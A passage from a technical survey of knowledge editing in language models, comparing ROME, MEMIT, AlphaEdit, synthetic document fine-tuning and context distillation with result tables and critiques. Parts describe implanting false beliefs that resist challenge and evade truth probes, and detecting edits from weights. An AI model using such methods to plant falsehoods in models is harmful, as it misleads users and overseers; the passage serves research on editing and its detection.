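| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The ROME masks also worked on ten relations that were absent from training, reversing 77% of those edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on Llama 3.2.

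A mask trained on other facts can't contain the original answers to the test facts, so the network must still hold them somewhere. They could be in other layers or in the edited matrix itself, since ROME adds a correction to the old weights without deleting them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Does an amplified signal explain it?

To find out how edits suppress the old answer, Holmov and colleagues converted each layer's contribution to the residual stream into a score for the answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edit raised the edited layer's score from 0.13 to 4.55. Later attention layers also contributed more, while later MLP layers changed little. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention.

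Some researchers conclude that the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, to which later attention layers give more weight than to the original fact. They call this overattention, and think it both makes edits work and explains why edits rarely carry over to related questions.

The evidence supports only part of this account, because the scores measure how much attention layers add to the answer, not how strongly they attend to the subject. An attention head can add more to the answer just because the state it copies has changed, as in the earlier example where a head extracted "Intel" after a ROME edit.

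The boost to the answer's probability was also much weaker in Llama 3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the unedited model gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, and the model edited with ROME gave the new answers 0.87. In Llama 3.2, the figures were 0.000025 and 0.0002. Measured in standard deviations, the difference was 3.78 in GPT-2 XL and 0.34 in Llama 3.2. Yet the mask reversed almost as many edits in Llama 3.2, so a large boost does not seem to be essential. The Llama figures may be unreliable, however, because ROME changed that model's top answer in 99.5% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with such a low probability for the new answer.

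Another problem is that the mask removes original weights along with the edit. Suppose an edit changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.52. Undoing the edit would subtract 0.02, but the mask sets the whole weight to zero. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had made large updates to only 18% of the weights that the mask removed. The average update across all the removed weights was a tenth of the average for the whole matrix.

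Holmov and colleagues also tried reversing edits without a trained mask, and found that setting the largest weights in the edited matrix to zero worked far better than restoring their original values. Zeroing therefore does something other than undo the edit's changes to the weights. The trained mask may block a path that the layer's output normally takes to later layers. Its zeros were concentrated, removing 74.6% of the weights for one of the layer's 1,600 outputs but less than 10% for most.

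In a further experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and edit success fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as evidence that edits need the masked weights, although more than a third of the edits still succeeded. But they had trained the mask to make old answers more likely than new ones, and ROME finds its new value by replacing the layer's output, a step that doesn't use the masked matrix. The mask may therefore have weakened the finished edits, as it did in the first experiment. A random mask of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

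Holmov and colleagues did not test MEND or AlphaEdit, so their results don't show whether all editors that change weights work like this.

### A similar pattern in four editors

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and in-context editing, which puts the new fact and 16 worked examples before the question. They measured how much each attention or MLP layer contributes to an answer $y$ at the last token of the prompt:

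$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream before the layer acts and $c$ is what the layer adds. If an attention layer raises the probability of "limestone" from 0.01 to 0.04, its contribution is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. To isolate the effect of an edit, Cao and colleagues subtracted each layer's contribution in the unedited model. They did this for about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per editor, on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B.

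Successful edits showed a similar pattern with all four editors. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP layers in the middle of the model made the old answer less probable. The pattern can't be specific to changing an MLP matrix, because it also appeared with in-context editing, which changes no weights. It may simply be how a transformer arrives at a different answer, since only attention can carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

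The same four editors scored very differently on 120 CounterFact edits:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL: edit success | GPT-2 XL: generalization | GPT-2 XL: locality | Llama 2: edit success | Llama 2: generalization | Llama 2: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97 | 9 | 80 | 45 | 43 | 44 |
| ROME | 100 | 80 | 86 | 100 | 81 | 91 |
| MEMIT | 81 | 45 | 99 | 100 | 83 | 94 |
| In-context editing | 99 | 70 | 17 | 100 | 89 | 34 |

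On GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning and ROME made edits almost equally well, but fine-tuning generalized to 9% of reworded prompts and ROME to 80%. A pattern that both editors share cannot by itself explain that gap. The pattern could still be stronger with one editor than the other, but Cao and colleagues compared it only qualitatively. They also measured it on the prompts used for the edits, whereas generalization and locality depend on how the model responds to other prompts.

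Their steering experiment is more direct evidence that attention matters. They left the weights unchanged and altered the model's activations at the last token as it ran. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, altering attention outputs produced the new answer 98% of the time, while altering MLP outputs did so 3% of the time. This is consistent with ROME's success in editing an MLP layer, because ROME acts at the subject's name, not at the last token.

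### Over-attention and poor locality

Attention helps explain why edits spoil other answers. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested locality with prompts about the edited subject's other properties and with prompts that put the edited statement before a question about a neighboring subject. Both tests again revealed far more damage than ordinary neighborhood prompts did.

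In the edited model, some attention heads attended too strongly from the end of the prompt to the edited subject. The wrong answer tended to be more probable when attention had changed more. The correlation was 0.62 for prompts about the subject's other properties and 0.49 for prompts about neighboring subjects that followed the edited statement.

Wang and colleagues then ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten neighboring layers. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% on one test and by almost 90% on the other. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the experiment changed only the attention weights.

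To prevent the problem, they added a penalty to ROME's search for the new value $z$:

$$\gamma \sum_l \sum_{h \in H_l} D_{KL}\big(A_{l,h}\,\|\,A^{z}_{l,h}\big)$$

$A_{l,h}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the prompt's last token, and $A^{z}_{l,h}$ contains the same weights with $z$ in place. The set $H_l$ includes only heads that attend to the subject more strongly with $z$ in place than any head in that layer did without it. For MEND, a similar penalty was added to the hypernetwork's training. The table shows results for GPT-J under CounterFact's lenient rule for success.

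| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality: neighbors | Locality: subject's other properties | Locality: neighbors after the edited statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.86 | 17.70 | 82.43 | 79.73 | 61.99 |
| ROME | 99.88 | 99.58 | 80.26 | 11.94 | 30.42 |
| ROME with penalty | 99.76 | 96.36 | 80.86 | 27.75 | 49.35 |
| MEND | 98.70 | 92.30 | 11.80 | 24.46 | 5.40 |
| MEND with penalty | 95.60 | 92.80 | 11.90 | 39.73 | 7.38 |

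ROME edited the same layer with the same weight formula in both cases, so the improvement must come from the search for the new value. That search also ran for 80 steps instead of 20, but changing the number of steps in ordinary ROME did not balance edit success and locality as well.

The penalty lowered the average probability of the new answer on reworded prompts from 76.93% to 53.73%, a drop that the lenient rule partly hides. Much of the damage also remains, since the score for the subject's other properties is still 52 points below the unedited model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may also erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. This is plausible for ROME, because prompts about one subject share nearly the same key.

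Another of their experiments casts doubt on the claim that edits generally need over-attention. For 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, they prevented ROME's search from using changes in attention weights to make the new answer more probable. About half the edits still gave the new answer a probability above 95%, and their locality after the edited statement was 40.3%, compared with 16.0% for ordinary ROME. For the other half, edit success fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Some edits therefore seem to rely on these attention changes, while others work without them and do less damage.

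### When the old answer returns

The Tim Cook example showed that text before the prompt can bring back the old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In one of their examples, they edited Llama 3 8B Instruct to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edited model answered Trump when given the plain prompt, but Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came first. The other kinds of text they put before prompts were a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer and the old answer repeated several times.

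The table shows how often the old answer returned after the Wikipedia summary, in percent.

| Editor | Llama 3 8B: CounterFact | Llama 3 8B: ZsRE | Qwen2.5 7B: CounterFact | Qwen2.5 14B: CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.45 | 67.61 | 53.57 | 45.24 |
| MEND | 35.16 | 47.89 | 41.67 | – |
| ROME | 54.95 | 33.80 | 55.95 | 59.52 |
| MEMIT | 52.75 | 43.66 | 34.52 | 74.21 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53 | 43.66 | 53.57 | 72.62 |

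These figures don't measure how often edits fail in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit revert. The ranking of the five methods also changes with the dataset and model. On Llama 3, AlphaEdit was the worst with CounterFact, but with ZsRE it tied with MEMIT, and fine-tuning was the worst. MEMIT was the best on the smaller Qwen model and the worst on the larger one.

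In early layers, the added text seems to make the new answer less prominent at the end of the subject's name, and in later layers it seems to lead some attention heads to carry the old answer to the end of the prompt. When Xie and colleagues switched off the heads that most strongly promoted the old answer, the old answer's average probability after ROME edits to Llama 3 fell from 57.17% to 35.58%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.49% to 20.71%, so these heads explain only part of why the model reverts to the old answer.

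This is weaker evidence than the mask experiment for the old fact surviving in the weights, because the model may recover the old answer from the added text instead of from memory, as with "iPhone" in the Tim Cook example. Holmov and colleagues used ordinary CounterFact prompts, which don't contain clues to the old answer.

### Distorted representations of related facts

Edits can also disturb how a model represents a whole group of related things. To study this, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts about 2,048 entities. They arranged all the entities in a ring three times, each time in a different random order. Each fact specified which entity was one to four steps from another, in a given direction around one of the rings. After training, the model's internal representations of the entities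 also formed rings.

They then used ROME to insert false facts, moving the answer between one and four steps from the correct entity. To measure the distortion, they computed the distance between the representations of every pair of entities. If $D$ is the matrix of these distances before the edit and $D_*$ the matrix after it, the distortion is

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D\|}{\|D\|}$$

where the double bars measure a matrix's overall size, as in ROME's formula. The table shows the distortion and the change in accuracy for facts in a different ring, which ROME was supposed to preserve.

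| Distance from the correct answer | Distortion | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.80 | −1.91 |
| 2 steps | 20.84 | −66.70 |
| 3 steps | 25.32 | −75.49 |
| 4 steps | 27.28 | −75.42 |

Even correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly reduced its accuracy on other facts by about 22 points on average. Differences in distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much accuracy fell.

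Damage this large probably occurs only in such a small model, since one edited matrix is a large part of a two-layer network. But Nishi and colleagues found a similar trend in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which represents the months of the year as a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months, such as changing the month eight months after January from September to August. The farther the edits moved the answers, the more they distorted the ring and the lower the model scored on a revised version of MMLU.

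MEMIT and AlphaEdit also caused more distortion in the small model when the new answer was farther from the old one. This helps explain why some edits do more harm than others, but not why one editor outperforms another.

### How strongly an edit stands out in the weights

Suppressed facts, over-attention, reversion and distortion all occur with more than one editor, and none of them puts the editors in a consistent order. A clearer difference between editors is how strongly a single edit stands out in the matrix it changes. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, measured this using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

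$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The components are ordered from largest $\sigma_i$ to smallest. If an edit dominates the matrix, it should be in the first few. Youssef and colleagues removed the largest components and checked whether the model's next token matched the one it gave before the edit. This method needs no training and no information about the edited fact.

In a separate test, the researchers trained one of the model's layers to name the new answer when given an edited matrix but no prompt about the fact. The table shows the results of both tests, with the number of removed components that worked best in each case.

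| Editor | Model | Components removed | Original answer restored | New answer identified from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 1 | over 70% | 99.45% |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.52% | 99.40% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 54.88% | 91.19% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% | 1.89% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,162 | 64% | 2.83% |

After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, removing only the largest component of the edited matrix restored 87.10% of the original answers. AlphaEdit's edits were far harder to find. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to its projection, which keeps edits away from directions that ordinary keys use. The matrix that AlphaEdit changes in GPT-2 XL has at most 1,600 components, so removing 475 of them also removes much of the original matrix. AlphaEdit's reversal scores are therefore weaker evidence about where its edits lie than the scores for MEND and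 ROME.

This difference between editors doesn't match their ranking on locality. MEND's and ROME's edits are both easy to identify in GPT-2 XL, but when Meng and colleagues tested both editors on that model, ROME's locality was about twice MEND's. As with the heatmaps of weight changes, the concentration of an edit does not predict how well it preserves other answers.

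## Edits compared with training on documents

An edited model can give the new answer to a direct question and still answer related questions as if nothing had changed. Training on varied documents or on multi-step questions makes a model much better at using a new fact, but it takes far more text and compute. Some of the advantage comes from the training data and some from the update method, and only a few experiments separate the two effects.

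### Ripple effects

Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for the prime minister of the United Kingdom from Liz Truss to Rishi Sunak. The model should now also give a different answer when asked which company the prime minister's father-in-law co-founded. That question takes three steps:

1. The prime minister is Rishi Sunak, which is the new fact.
2. Sunak's wife is Akshata Murty, whose father is N. R. Narayana Murthy.
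3. Murthy co-founded Infosys.

The model may already contain all the facts needed for the last two steps, so the edit only has to supply the first. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version, "Who is the prime minister's wife?", as a typical question that edited models get wrong.

Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. Two sets of tests from 2023 made measuring them a standard part of evaluation. Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and Zhong and colleagues introduced MQuAKE, whose questions can depend on several edits at once.

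The way locate-then-edit methods work suggests why they do badly here. ROME searches for a value that makes the model write "Rishi Sunak" at the end of one prompt. The search doesn't reward the model for having "Sunak" available in an earlier layer, where later layers could use it to look up his wife. The edit may also never be triggered by a question that doesn't name the United Kingdom, such as one about the First Lord of the Treasury, a post the prime minister also holds. Edit success and generalization scores are high in both cases because the prompts used to measure them name the subject and ask for the new answer directly.

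### Testing depth of belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether new facts behave like ones a model learned in its original training, a property they call belief depth. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct 24 false facts, one at a time, each described in several paragraphs. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

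- **Prompting** puts the false fact in the model's instructions. The researchers had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the best one.
- **AlphaEdit** received the same description, split into single-sentence claims and rewritten as a subject, an old object and a new object.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF)** trains the model with LoRA on about 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

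The researchers measured generality with tasks that never state the fact. For the cake example, the model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Models with the fact in their prompt and models trained on documents both did well, except on the least plausible facts, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

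When challenged directly, prompted models often gave up the false fact, while document-trained models usually kept it. In one test, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, and document-trained models sometimes tried to persuade it. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In tests with Qwen3 32B, using up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, the model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through in at most 10% of cases.

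The third measure is a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues first trained one on ordinary facts. After the model was given a false fact through prompting or document training, the probe usually classified that fact as true and the correct fact as false.

They then made the test harder by adding 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B and including all but the fact being tested in the probe's training data. This probe classified most of the false facts correctly. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated shortly before. Most of the false facts therefore still differed from genuine knowledge in some way. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats them as false, because the synthetic documents used words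 for surprise unusually often and the probe may have been responding to that.

A model that stayed in a role consistently could also pass the behavioral tests. In a check for this, an ordinary model told to pretend that a false fact was true did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinize its answers. This makes simple pretending an unlikely explanation for the document-trained models' results, but it doesn't rule out a role that the model keeps up under pressure.

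### Where document training fails

Document training works least well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability that the unedited model assigned to the false answer predicted success fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures.

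The training can also make a model bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. One model, trained on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, was approved, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Ordinary locality scores could miss this, since the rest of the answer may be correct. Mixing in web pages reduced the problem, as did starting each document with a special marker and leaving the marker out of the loss. This teaches the model to raise the subject mainly when the marker is present. With both remedies, the models still mentioned the new facts somewhat more often than the original model.

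Learning from documents doesn't always carry over to other tasks. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their behavior on downstream tasks or loosely related questions. Those experiments measured attitudes, which may carry over less easily than a definite fact such as an oven temperature.

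### Separating the documents from the method

AlphaEdit did not use the 40,000 documents, so Slocum and colleagues tested whether a lack of data could explain its poor results. They gave it many rewordings of each claim, and the results did not consistently improve.

The required format may be a larger obstacle. One claim was that a 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by a surprisingly narrow 52% to 48%. Shortening this to "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" omits Kansas and abortion. Keeping the full context adds information from the rest of the sentence to the key, which should represent only the subject. The comparison therefore tests AlphaEdit on a task that suits it badly, and is weak evidence about how it handles simple facts like the statue's material.

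To isolate the effect of the data in document training, the researchers kept the training method and the number of documents the same but varied how many different prompts they used to generate the documents. At one extreme, all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of a single description. Greater variety made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers about indirect consequences. The data alone can therefore determine whether a model can apply a fact beyond answering direct questions about it.

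Generating the documents for one fact cost around $80 with the model the researchers mostly used. The documents were about 500 tokens each and totaled 20 million tokens, though training usually began to instill the false facts after 1 to 5 million. An edit with MEMIT takes seconds, so someone who only needs to correct a single answer quickly has little reason to generate thousands of documents. The expense may be worthwhile for a developer who wants a change to affect the model's reasoning.

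### Learning from stories and multi-step questions

Gao and colleagues' method needs less text. To teach a model that Robert Sterling is now the chief executive of McDonald's, it works as follows:

1. Another model writes a background story about the appointment.
2. The model being updated recalls related facts, such as the company's slogan, and writes questions that combine them with the new one. An example is "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
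3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers the questions with the story in its prompt.
4. A second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without seeing the story.

The student's training minimizes

$$D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\ \|\ p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

where $q$ is the question, $c$ the story and $r$ the response, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the teacher and student. This technique is called context distillation.

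The researchers compared it with several alternatives on Qwen3 32B, using two tests. FictBio uses realistic changes, such as a fictional person becoming a company's chief executive. The other test is a version of MQuAKE with false facts, some of them absurd, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. The table shows results when the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

| Method | FictBio: generalization | FictBio: locality | FictBio: portability | FictBio: questions needing several new facts | MQuAKE: portability |
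|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 85.9 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 100 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 36.5 | 23.7 |
| Distillation on direct questions | 98.2 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 62.5 | 36.0 |
| Distillation on multi-step questions | 99.4 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 | 89.0 |

The last two methods use the same training procedure and differ only in their questions, so the gap between them shows the effect of the data. Multi-step questions raised portability by 53 points on MQuAKE but only 5 on FictBio.

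The two middle rows both use direct questions but train the model differently. Distillation was much better on questions that needed several new facts. The student learns from the full probabilities of a teacher that has read the story, so it may pick up information that the answers alone don't contain.

AlphaEdit scored 82 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning on portability in FictBio, though neither method used multi-step questions in training. The lack of such questions therefore can't explain most of AlphaEdit's deficit on realistic facts. Fine-tuning did use paraphrased questions, so the gap reflects both the update method and the wording of the data.

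AlphaEdit did worse still when Qwen3 reasoned step by step before answering. Its edit success on FictBio fell from 96.5% to 17.5%. This is a serious problem when editing models that normally reason at length, and tests that ask for an immediate answer don't reveal it.

Gao's own method also performed poorly on reasoning when the new facts were implausible. On MQuAKE, portability fell from 89.0% to 43.6%, because the model's output sometimes included the new fact, labeled it fictional and reverted to the old one. Training the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised the score to 83.0%. On FictBio, the same change lowered accuracy on questions with several new facts from 99.0% to 58.3%, apparently because the student repeated steps from the teacher's reasoning that didn't apply.

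When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with bare statements, edit success and portability fell substantially. The teacher model often reasoned as if the user wanted it to go along with a bare statement, and the student model learned to do the same. Slocum and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model on conversations that included instructions to pretend a false fact was true. The model stopped giving the false answers once they removed the instructions.

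### Half a million updates

Real updates arrive in large numbers. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Its 506,035 question-answer pairs, divided into eight consecutive groups, contain 6.9 million tokens in total, about a third of what Slocum's team used to teach a single fact.

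Thede and colleagues gave the same pairs to every method, so differences in training text can't explain the results. They tested ROME, its corrected version R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE on five models with seven or eight billion parameters. They also tested two alternatives. Retrieval keeps the pairs outside the model and puts the two most similar ones in the prompt. Continual fine-tuning trains a small LoRA add-on for ten passes over each group in turn.

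On Llama 2 7B, ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen to about the unedited model's level. Continual fine-tuning worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then declined. Averaging each new add-on with the earlier ones, at a weight of 0.25, slowed learning at first but prevented most of the later forgetting.

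Some of fine-tuning's advantage probably comes from its repeated passes over each group of facts, which let it correct interference between them. Thede and colleagues found strong evidence against using the older editors at this scale, but they did not test the best current ones, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit.

Retrieval did best overall. Its accuracy on the updates was nearly perfect, almost three times that of the editing methods, and it at most doubled the time needed to answer. The near-perfect score is unsurprising because the test repeats questions already in the store. Its accuracy of 78.64% on reworded questions and 66.16% on questions written in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective is a fairer measure.

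Even retrieval barely improved answers to two-step questions. For example, the podcast is named after the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod. A question that combines these facts doesn't mention the iPod, so a search for similar questions can easily miss the second fact. Retrieval found both facts for only about 10% of the two-step questions, and even when it did, the models often failed to combine them. Keeping a fact outside the model avoids damaging the weights but doesn't solve the problem of ripple effects.

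### Do edits survive later fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting its facts. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then trained them on unrelated tasks, mainly common-sense reasoning questions. They fine-tuned with LoRA, DoRA (a variant that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately) and full fine-tuning. The table shows edit success after 1,000 ZsRE edits.

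| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

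LoRA and DoRA weakened the edits in every case. MEND's edit success fell by about 18 points after DoRA on each of four models. The effect of full fine-tuning ranged from almost none on GPT-J to the loss of most edits on Llama 2. Training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, erased more edits than training on the common-sense questions.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to erase than MEMIT's. The difference is clearest on Llama 2, but MEMIT started with far fewer successful edits there and still had slightly fewer after LoRA fine-tuning. On GPT-J, the two methods lost about the same share of their successful edits after LoRA, and on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT lost a slightly larger share.

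The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are vulnerable because they lie in directions that other text doesn't use, so the fine-tuning loss doesn't protect them. But plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the keys of the training text, so it would barely change the matrix in those directions. LoRA can change it there because LoRA starts from a random matrix. The explanation therefore remains possible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

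Cheng and colleagues' measurements of activations support a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning erases edits whose effect on activations is small. Fine-tuning changed activations much more than editing did, and across more layers. The edits that were erased had also changed activations less than the edits that survived. Cheng and colleagues did not test facts learned from documents, so we don't know whether those last longer.

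When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. If edits only suppress old facts, fine-tuning can evidently affect more than the suppression.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, training only some layers probably erased about as many edits as training all of them, although they report that it erased more. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 with CounterFact, they report edit success of 57.80% when training only the edited layers, 60.30% when training only the others, and 90.55% when training all layers. The last figure is probably a copying error, because it exactly matches the paper's DoRA result for GPT-2 XL. The corresponding result for Llama 2 is 56.90%.
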